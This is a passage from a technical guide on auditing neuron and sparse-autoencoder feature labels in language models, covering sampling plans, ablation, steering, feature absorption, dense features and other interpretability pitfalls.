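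Importance sampling is a more general way to reduce the reading. The tester deliberately draws some inputs more often than chance would, then gives each one less weight in the final estimate to correct for this. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used it on neurons in image models, where paid raters had to say whether each image showed the concept in the label. Rating every image for one neuron and one label would have cost about $600, and a small random sample often contained no image of the concept. They drew image i with a probability proportional to

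|a_i × c_i + 0.001|.

Here a_i is the neuron's activation and c_i is an estimate of whether the concept is present, made by a model that takes little compute. Both are standardized by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The small constant gives every image some chance of selection. Sampling this way used a thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach about the same accuracy.

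The researchers wanted to estimate a correlation, and their formula is less suitable for finding unpredicted activations. Suppose that 1% of the images show the concept and the cheap model outputs only yes or no. Then c_i is about 9.95 for images with the concept and −0.10 for images without it. An auditor wants to find strongly active images without the concept, but these are about 99 times less likely to be drawn than equally active images with it. The researchers also tried a version that uses only the activation, with a probability proportional to a_i² plus a small constant. It estimated the correlation less accurately, though still much better than random sampling, and it gives equally active images the same probability whether or not they show the concept. It heavily favors strong activations, so an auditor should still sample each part of the activation range separately.

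Finding missing activations requires a different shortcut, because the relevant texts are inactive and running the model doesn't distinguish them from other inactive texts. Generating texts works well. "Saturday" may be rare in a collection of legal documents, but a model asked for sentences about days of the week will use it often. If it appears in one generated text out of 20, 60 texts (3/0.05) give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

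### When a search finds nothing

If an auditor checks n random texts and finds no mismatch, then with 95% confidence mismatches occur in fewer than about 3/n of such texts. For 3,000 texts, that limit is about one in 1,000. This may not be very reassuring, because an assistant that answers a million messages a day would receive a one-in-100,000 trigger about ten times daily.

The limit also applies only to texts from the same collection, and only to mismatches that the judge can recognize. A component might respond to a password that appears nowhere in the collection, and testing more random texts from the collection would never reveal this.

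An auditor can't use close negatives or generated texts to set a limit of this kind for ordinary use, because nobody knows how their frequencies compare with those of real inputs. If 60 generated texts all activate the component, the auditor can conclude that it fails to activate on fewer than about 5% of the texts this writer would produce for this label. That is decent evidence that the label isn't too broad, but it doesn't show whether the component has other triggers or how it affects the output.

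### A sampling plan for one component

The plan below assumes the component is active on about one text in 1,000. The counts come from the arithmetic above and from published practice, not from an experiment comparing different mixes.

First, run the model on 300,000 random texts from an ordinary collection and on 100,000 from each of two very different ones, such as source code and a second language. Save the activations, and set aside every text that the labeling model saw. Then give a judge the following texts:

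| Source | Number of texts | Mismatch to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Active texts from the ordinary collection, 30 from each tenth of the activations | 300 | Text does not fit the label |
| Active texts from the two other collections, 100 from each | 200 | Text does not fit the label |
| Close negatives found by text similarity | 60 | Text fits the label |
| Texts that activate one of eight similar features but not this one, four for each | 32 | Text fits the label |
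| Texts generated to fit the label | 60 | Component is inactive |
| Ten matched pairs and 20 attempts to break the label | 40 | Component does not do what the label predicts |
| Random inactive texts | 100 | Text fits the label |

The 300 active texts have at least a 95% chance of including a given trigger that accounts for 1% of the component's active texts. The 60 close negatives and the 60 generated texts each have at least a 95% chance of including a given kind of failure that affects 5% of their group. Random inactive texts will reveal little about the component, but they show how often the judge wrongly says that a text fits. These random texts are the first to cut if money is short.

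This makes 792 texts, which a judge could read for about five cents at the detection price above, not counting the cost of generating the texts. Checking for the judge's mistakes will take more effort. The raters hired by Oikarinen and colleagues were wrong about 13% of the time, and a judge with that error rate would report around 100 false mismatches. If a second judge made mistakes independently, both would misjudge only about 13 texts. Two language models will probably share some mistakes, so a person should read every mismatch on which the judges agree.

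For each mismatch that survives, the auditor should write ten variations on the text and run the model on them. If the mismatch recurs, it is worth investigating. One example in the original sample is therefore enough to start with, and the auditor doesn't need to search another few hundred thousand texts for a second.

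## Checking a component's effect on the output

The sampling plan shows only when a component is active, so it can't show that the invented "days of the week" neuron pushes replies toward postponement. To find that out, the auditor has to change the neuron's activation and see how the output changes.

This second comparison also needs a prediction, and most labels don't contain one. The label "days of the week," for example, describes only inputs. The auditor might add a guess that the neuron makes the names of days more likely, and should write it down before intervening, because almost any list of affected words can look reasonable afterward. If the guess is wrong, the label may still be right about the inputs, but the component has an unexpected effect. Researchers have discovered unknown functions by investigating such effects.

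### Ablation

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, set out how to ablate an SAE feature. Let h be the model's activation at the SAE's layer, z the SAE's list of feature strengths for it, and D the decoder that rebuilds an activation from such a list. The researchers decode the list twice, once as it is and once with feature j set to zero:

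h_base = D(z)

h_removed = D(z with z_j = 0)

They then run the rest of the model on each version and subtract:

effect of removal = logits(h_removed) − logits(h_base)

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If a token's logit rises when the feature is removed, the feature had been lowering that logit.

The baseline is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation rather than the original activation, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose the untouched model gives "Monday" a logit of 12.0 after "The meeting is on". With the reconstruction in place the logit is 11.2, and with the feature removed as well it is 11.1. Removing the feature therefore lowers the logit by 0.1, and the other 0.8 of the total drop comes from the SAE's error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026)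 uses the same baseline for the same reason.

Another solution is to calculate the SAE's error, h − D(z), and add it back after removing the feature. The unmodified model is then the right baseline. With an ordinary linear decoder, both methods subtract the feature's direction multiplied by its strength from the activation. The measured effects can still differ because the later layers start from slightly different activations.

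Neurons and attention heads need no reconstruction, but the auditor has to choose what to replace their output with. Zero is a sensible value for an SAE feature, which is zero on most inputs. For a head, zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's average output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with zero, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes information that varies between the texts but keeps what they share. For example, if every reference text contains a name, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but not that there is one.

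Ablating an SAE feature affects the output only on inputs where the feature is active, and even there the effect may be very small. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) selected 300 features partly because their activations were correlated with whether the model answered correctly. Ablating them one at a time changed the model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by an average of 0.0125 percentage points.

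### Steering

To steer with a feature, a researcher adds a multiple of its direction d_j to the activation:

h_steered = h + α d_j

α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value reverses its direction. Unlike ablation, steering works on inputs where the feature is inactive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning, describes ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary for a behavior on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a particular context.

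Steering can greatly exaggerate what a feature normally does. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on the names of people, films and places the model doesn't know. Earlier researchers had steered the model with this feature by adding a vector about twice as large as the activation, and the model then declined to answer nearly every question about unknown names. This seemed to show that the model uses the feature to decide when to admit ignorance.

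Che and Li tested this by copying the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one. They measured

share reproduced = (change in behavior after copying the value) / (natural difference between the two questions)

A share of 1 would mean that the feature's ordinary value is enough to produce the behavior. The actual share was small, and the model declined more often only when steering pushed the feature beyond its natural range. The test can detect real effects, as it did for a separate direction connected with refusing instructions. A set of 147 subject-verb agreement features also reproduced much of the natural difference. So before treating a steering result as a lead, an auditor should compare the steered value with the highest value the component reaches on ordinary text.

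Strong steering can also damage the model. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found that feature steering substantially worsened performance even when it controlled the target behavior. *Many Are My Names* (2026) guards against chance results by steering in both directions and accepting an effect only if it appears both with and without randomness in the model's word choice. It draws conclusions from an effect's direction and consistency but not its size, because the steering strength is set by convention.

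### One feature, many effects

A prediction such as "this feature makes the names of days more likely" depends on the feature having the same effect every time. Hoang and colleagues tested whether this holds in Gemma-2-2B by ablating the same feature in up to 64 contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. They studied three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features.

The researchers distinguished two roles a feature can play. A value-like feature carries a fixed piece of information. For example, a feature for Paris could matter whether the prompt is about the capital of France, European cities or tourist destinations. To find value-like features, they used questions about which country a city is in and selected the features needed to change the model's answer.

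A pointer-like feature helps the model perform an operation on whatever content the prompt contains. In one task, the prompt contains the nonsense sequence "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeats the first five words. The model should then produce "enlarged". A feature that helps with this copying has to promote "enlarged" in this prompt and a different word when the sequence changes. The researchers looked for pointer-like features that were active on at least 90% of the examples of such a task.

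To measure consistency, they treated each change in the logits as a direction and averaged the similarity over all pairs of contexts:

consistency = average of (Δ_a · Δ_b) / (|Δ_a| |Δ_b|)

Δ_a and Δ_b are the changes in the logits in contexts a and b when the feature is removed. The result is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same direction. If the result is low, the effects may still follow a looser pattern, such as varying within a few shared directions, and the researchers checked for several such patterns. The table adds up their results for the three SAEs. It leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts and counts a pointer-like feature once for each task in which it was selected.

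| Pattern of effects | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few shared directions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Opposite directions on one axis, or several clusters | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern identified | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only about 0.2% of the value-like features and 1.3% of the pointer-like ones had one consistent direction. The exact percentages depend on the researchers' thresholds, and the study covers one layer of one fairly small model. But the large "no pattern" group doesn't undermine the main finding, because those features had already failed the test for a single direction.

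Features with inconsistent effects can still be important. In one task, the model had to produce the label that the prompt attached to certain words. Removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average.

An auditor who averages a feature's effects over many texts may find almost nothing, because the changes cancel out. The auditor needs to record each change with its text. For a pointer-like feature, the prediction should also describe the operation, such as "raises the logit of the word that followed last time", because no fixed list of words would be right for every text.

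### Features that direct attention

Some features have effects that no list of output words would describe. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for such features in the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, without running any text through the models.

They first compared each feature's direction with the weights that turn the last layer's activation into logits. This gives a score for every token the feature could promote. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models had top tokens that formed a coherent group. The exact share means little because the thresholds were partly a matter of choice, but the top tokens of many features clearly did not form any recognizable group.

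Liu and Deng then examined attention. In each head, every position in a text has a query and a key, which are both lists of numbers. The head gives an earlier position more weight when its key is a good match for the current position's query. A feature that is active at some position changes both lists there. For features i and j, the match is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where q_i is what feature i adds to the query, k_j is what feature j adds to the key, and d is the length of the lists. After converting these scores into simulated attention weights, the researchers looked for two kinds of specialist. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its weight to just ten features in at least one head. A key hub receives an average weight of more than 25% from the ten features that attend to it most. They found both kinds at every depth.

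Ablation confirmed the predictions. The researchers removed each specialist on the text that activated it most and compared the change in attention with the change from removing a similar feature that wasn't a specialist. In the typical pair, removing the query specialist changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing the similar feature, and removing the key hub changed it at least 9 times as much.

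Features with recognizable words can also be attention specialists. In the early layers of Llama, features that recognize particular input tokens could have more influence on attention than the others. In Gemma, though, the most influential features mostly lacked recognizable words. Suppose a feature without recognizable words is active on the first word of each clause and makes later positions attend to that word. Its label might be "words at the start of clauses", and steering might produce no theme. An auditor would have to look at the attention weights to see what the feature does, then run another test to see whether the change in attention affects the output. Liu and Deng did not run that test on their specialists.

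### Choosing which features to test

Ablating every feature on every text takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rank features first by how closely their activations track a behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this ranking poorly predicts the effects of an intervention.

In their example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed the activation much less but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

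A model may have two features that always have the same activation, even though its output depends only on the second. The first will still be perfectly correlated with the output, but steering with it will not change the output. Running the model on ordinary text can't reveal this difference, because the two activations differ only when someone intervenes on one of them.

Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the effect from the gradient, which measures how fast a chosen output changes as each number in the activation changes:

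estimated effect = average of (planned change to the activation · gradient)

This takes one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that developers use in training. The researchers compared the estimates with real ablations in four models, counting only ablations that had some effect. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which extrapolates from the correlation between a feature and the output, was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token and so often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

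The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers steered features at five times their maximum activation, most estimates were off by more than half. The auditor also has to choose the output in advance. A gradient for "Turkish" shows which features affect that word, but the auditor would miss an effect on another word. Computing the gradient takes little compute, so it is useful for shortlisting features for a behavior the auditor already suspects, but comparing all the logits before and after an ablation is better for finding unexpected effects.

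Sometimes a feature's trigger does predict its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images in ways that should make a driving model stop. Directly amplifying the features that responded most to the edits tended to change the model's braking as expected.

### Describing a component from its output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the "competition" feature that promotes war, proposed two ways of writing descriptions from a component's effects.

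The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that produce the logits, much as Liu and Deng did later. A language model then reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description. The second, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model under study processes 32 short random texts. The language model then reads the tokens whose logits changed most on average. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but unlike TokenChange, it ignores everything the later layers do with the feature.

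To compare the descriptions, the researchers gave a judge model three sets of text, one written while they amplified the feature and two written while they amplified other features. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2 features, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts, 56.5% with VocabProj's and 54.9% with TokenChange's. Combining the methods raised this to about 66%. Descriptions based on activating texts were usually better at predicting when a feature would be active. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that labels with good scores were poor at identifying the neurons the model used.

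The researchers also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features. The two were similar for 41%. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection. An auditor could start with this group, since each disagreement takes little computation to find. However, one example in the group has two very vague descriptions, so a disagreement may only mean that both descriptions are poor.

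Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature when random text doesn't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 2B features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that no text in its collection had activated them. For each feature, they had a language model write 150 sentences from the output descriptions and made another 1,450 short sequences from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had identified. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, 62% of the features activated on at least one of these inputs, compared with only 9.1% in the MLP layers, where the neurons are.

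Of the features that were successfully activated, 73% responded to an input of only a start marker and one token. Some of these responses may be accidental, since each feature was given 1,600 attempts. Hardly any real users send a single token, but the method still gives auditors a starting point when looking for a rare trigger.

### The backup heads

The best-known discovery of this kind came from Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", and on average the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one.

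The researchers traced this to a circuit, a group of components that work together on the task. The circuit ends in three attention heads, which they called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. If that account were complete, removing all three should have severely reduced the model's performance, but the difference between the two logits fell by only 5%.

To find out why, they repeated their original search in the damaged model. They replaced each head's output with what it produced for a sentence about unrelated people, but only along the direct route from that head to the logits. They found eight heads that were now supplying the answer and called these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like weak name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favored the wrong name, and one seemed to track the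 subjects of clauses.

Testing heads one at a time would probably have missed the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of removing each one alone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time (chance is 50%). This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed.

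The experiment shows that "copies the right name" correctly describes three heads but does not fully explain the behavior. It does not show that the backup heads ever act as backups in normal use, when the name movers are intact. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

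### Copy suppression

The same study also found that two heads with a strong direct effect on the answer, 10.7 and 11.10, pushed the model away from the right name. This contradicts the assumption that a head active in a task helps with it. Wang and colleagues named these heads negative name movers and guessed that they might help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They took the cases where removing the head made the model's predictions worse and sampled from the 5% where it had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, earlier layers were predicting a word that had already appeared in the text, and the head attended to that word and lowered its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses that prediction, which leaves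 more probability for "war".

So the head's main function is to correct a tendency to repeat words, which has nothing to do with names. This correction usually helps, but in the sentences about Mary and John the right answer happens to be a repeated word, so the head makes the right answer less likely.

McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head this explains. They removed everything it does except copy suppression and compared the damage with that from removing its direct effect on the output altogether:

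share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change with the whole effect removed)

The researchers' description accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output. They adapted this kind of measure from causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about a model's internals. The remaining 23% is also interesting to an auditor because it may contain another function. Or it may only reflect simplifications in the description, which doesn't say exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

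Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation that occurs when the name movers are removed. Without them, no head copies the name as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation in that task. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which disputes the idea of self-repair, tested how heads respond as the name movers' contribution changes. All seven heads that followed its predicted pattern were already opposing the name movers before that contribution was changed.

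Weaker copy suppression cannot fully explain this compensation in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured this effect and increased contributions from other components in GPT-2 XL after removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The remaining components compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss, and 0.51 of that came from increased contributions by components other than the copy-suppression heads. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, these contributions were at least twice as large as the effect of weaker copy suppression.

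### Side effects of steering bias features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers had chosen the features based on the texts that activated them. They first found that steering any of the 29 at strengths from −5 to 5 on their scale left the model's general knowledge mostly intact.

The researchers expected a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" to affect the model's score on questions about gender bias. The feature raised that score by 10% across that range, which meant more bias. Its label was based on topics, so it didn't indicate whether the feature would increase or reduce bias. The feature also raised the score for age bias by 13%, though it isn't necessarily active on texts about age.

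The political features had similar side effects. A feature labeled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

Nobody identified the function behind the unexpected immigration result. Anthropic suggested that the concepts might be correlated inside the model. If so, the pro-life feature might represent something broader, such as social conservatism, which an auditor could test with texts about taxes or religion. But the steering itself may be responsible. The researchers applied it to the question as well as the answer, and the immigration result is one of many combinations of features and tests. They also found that instructions in the prompt had side effects about as broad, so the connection between abortion and immigration may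 belong to the whole model rather than to this feature.

A later paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, gives another reason for caution. It compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in the original models, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. To check whether the pro-life feature normally affects answers about immigration, an auditor would have to find immigration questions on which the feature is active without steering, then ablate it and see whether the answers change.

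## Separating real leads from faults in the tools

Most mismatches are false leads, usually caused by a badly written label, a judge that misapplies the label, a quirk of the SAE, or the unusual way models process the start of a text. Each of these causes has a check that can detect it.

### Faults in the label

The 19 labels out of 50 that Parkhamchuk and Payne found inadequate give some idea of how often the label is to blame. They compared each automatic label with one written by a person, and asked whether it covered most of the activations, was brief, allowed for edge cases, had clear limits and mentioned any effect on the output. The 19 each failed at least one of these criteria, for four reasons:

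- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of a feature that is easier to understand from its effect on the output.
- Two were wrong. One of these described "short substrings", but the feature was active on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words to list weekdays and time ranges, where the human version needed 14.

The seven output features are the most useful to an auditor, because a feature whose label omits its effect on the output has a hidden function, though usually an uninteresting one. For example, one of them predicts words related to "applications". The three unreadable labels may not produce any mismatches. With only 50 features sampled, the 38% failure rate is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 52%. All 50 features came from one layer of one model.

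The auditor can check whether vague wording caused a mismatch by rewording the label without changing its meaning and asking the judge again. Van der Ben and colleagues did this on a larger scale by writing three paraphrases of each explanation and scoring all four versions on the same texts. If "lasagna" fits one version of the pizza label but not another, the label is too vague to test on lasagna. The model that writes the paraphrases should be different from the one that scores them. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same model for both and listed this as something to improve. Some explanations also contain details with no basis in the model, which is a known problem with natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in free text.

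### Faults in the judge

A good label can produce mismatches if the judge can't apply it. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability experts test 27 features by hand and then write labels for them. The judge classified 58.0% of the detection texts correctly with these labels and 85.1% with the automatic labels. One expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%, well below chance, although it had predicted the feature's behavior accurately in manual tests.

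Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in careful labels cause the judge to make mistakes. They also suggest that many features have no clean one-sentence description, which their data can't rule out. Either way, a long and careful label may produce more false mismatches than a crude one, so a person should apply the label to the text before anyone investigates further.

Replacing the judge with another model takes less work. In *From Input to Output* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol rescored descriptions of 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged, using the same evidence and rules but without seeing the earlier scores. The two models gave the same pass-or-fail verdict in 87.1% of cases for output effects and 80.4% for functions, so about a fifth of the verdicts on functions depended on which model was the judge.

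A third check tests the judge on a whole batch of features by giving it the wrong explanations. Chen had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations of 49 features on ordinary text. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the correct explanations and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. If a judge does about as well with shuffled explanations as with correct ones, it isn't using them, and the mismatches it reports are meaningless.

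### Testing a feature without a label

All these checks still involve a label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu found a way to test a feature without one. They collected 15 short excerpts that activated the feature, gave them to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it:

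sensitivity = (new texts that activate the feature) / (new texts)

They deliberately left descriptions out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatic description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6.1%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 (1.7%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.2. Parkhamchuk and Payne were therefore wrong to cite the study as showing that most interpretable features respond unreliably.

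Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that responds to 80% of suitable texts would still score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less under 0.01% of the time, so chance can't explain the 23 that scored that low.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check, the researchers showed raters several activating excerpts and one more text, without saying where it came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, the raters judged 79% "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They called only one of the 62 "unrelated", and rated all 16 texts written for other features "unrelated" or "weakly related". One of the researchers helped with the rating, and 24 real texts are too few to detect a modest difference, but most of the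 generated texts were good imitations.

The results cover 2,061 of the 10,000 features the researchers started with. They dropped features for which they found fewer than 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens, and features that were inactive on more than a tenth of their excerpts after the researchers shortened these to about 20 tokens. This left out rare features and many that depend on a longer context, which are probably the ones an auditor most wants to know about.

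An auditor can combine this test with texts written from the label. If those texts don't activate the feature but texts written from the excerpts do, the label is wrong. If neither kind activates it, rewriting the label probably won't help. The low sensitivity may mean that the SAE learned a feature with gaps in it, or that the feature depends on something that the writing model didn't reproduce and people didn't notice. People would probably have rated a text "indistinguishable" without realizing that none of its words ended in "u".

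### Feature absorption

One reason for such gaps is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered while studying how models spell (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that was active on words starting with "S", but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" also carried the information about its first letter.

This happens because training rewards an SAE for using few features. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and the word "short" as a direction w, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. When it reads "short", the activation is s + w. An SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

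- with a feature for s and a feature for w, each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2;
- with a single feature pointing along s + w, at strength √2 ≈ 1.41.

Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the single feature gets a lower penalty, whether the penalty is on the number of active features or on their total strength. The SAE therefore learns to keep the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example with four known concepts. The SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only together with another, its feature for the broader concept was inactive whenever the narrower one was present.

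*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes the typical result as a feature that is active on 95% of words starting with "S" and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. The missing 5% looks like a strange exception the model has learned.

The check for absorption begins with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activations. If the probe detects that "short" starts with "S" while the main feature for that letter is inactive, the model has the information but the SAE represents it elsewhere. The auditor then ablates the other active features one at a time. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. After the researchers removed the probe's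 direction from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly had the largest effect. When a broad SAE feature is inactive on one specific word, absorption should be the first explanation to consider. It could explain why the "sta" feature from DECODE was inactive on "state". It can't explain why the invented "days of the week" neuron is inactive on "Saturday", because a neuron is part of the model itself.

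The check requires labeled examples of the concept, which are easy to get for first letters and harder for something like sarcasm. It also stops working in later layers. After layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has already copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating a feature at the original word changes little.

A TopK SAE can also produce gaps because it keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so a feature can become inactive when others score slightly higher. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded texts without changing their meaning and recorded which features of a GPT-2 SAE became inactive. Features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the problem worse for rare features, because more of them then scored near the cutoff.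 An auditor should therefore check an inactive feature's score before the cutoff is applied, because its inactivity means little if it only just missed.

### Very dense features

Unpredicted activations are most common in features that are active almost everywhere. Ronge and colleagues found a Llama 3.1 feature labeled as referring to climate change that was active on more than 96% of tokens. A judge would report a mismatch on nearly every text, and none of those mismatches would have anything to do with climate change.

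Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that discarding such features as noise is often a mistake. They studied features active on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the directions of these features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations and are not an accident of the SAE's training.

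Sun and colleagues identified what some of these features do. Several track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others make all words that start with a particular letter more or less likely, and one pair affects how confident the model is in its next word. Another group seems to track whatever the current text is about, so no fixed topic label could be right for these features. One pair in this group separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered with eleven such pairs, a judge could nearly always match the result to examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, the judge couldn't decide in 53% to 80% of cases.

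Before reading any of a feature's mismatches, the auditor should measure the share of tokens on which it is active. If that share exceeds about 10%, the auditor should set the topic label aside and test whether the feature tracks position, first letters or the model's confidence. If one of these explains the activations, the label was wrong, and the feature has a real but probably routine function.

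### The start of the text

Developers usually put a special token at the start of every text, and many features respond to it regardless of their labels. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labeled "monetary values and financial information" had an activation of 156 on this token, far higher than on any ordinary word. In many cases, steering with such features still produced text about the labeled topics, so a huge activation at the start doesn't mean the label is otherwise wrong.

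*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains where these activations come from. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention performs the same calculation on it in every text. In nearly all the models tested, this led to huge activations at the first position, whatever the token was.

Chen points out that if the auditor leaves out the start token, an SAE trained with it treats the first real word as the outlier. A text beginning with "Invoices" might then appear to activate dozens of unrelated features. To check for this, the auditor can include the start token as in training, ignore its activations, and move the suspicious word to the middle of a longer text. If the mismatch disappears, the word's position caused it.

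Ignoring the first position isn't always enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much of the variation in a model's activations lies along one dominant direction. Leaving out the first position reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

In models with such a direction, some features can also look far more important than they are. The SAE rebuilds the direction from a few dozen features that also point partly in other directions, and the other parts cancel out. Ablating one of these features breaks the cancellation and damages the model's output. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. If an auditor ranks unexpected output effects by size, these artifacts could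 therefore fill the top of the list.

Training a second SAE is a good way to check a feature with a surprisingly large effect. It is less informative about other features, because between a third and just over half of them don't reappear in the second SAE.

### Features from random weights

An SAE can produce features that look meaningful even when there is little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. In the larger models, explanations of these features scored about as well as explanations of features from the original trained models. Text has structure that survives random processing, so an SAE can still learn a feature that is active on, say, the word "Tuesday".

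In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, another fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active, and a third let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point. These SAEs scored up to 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Scores were also close for picking out concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

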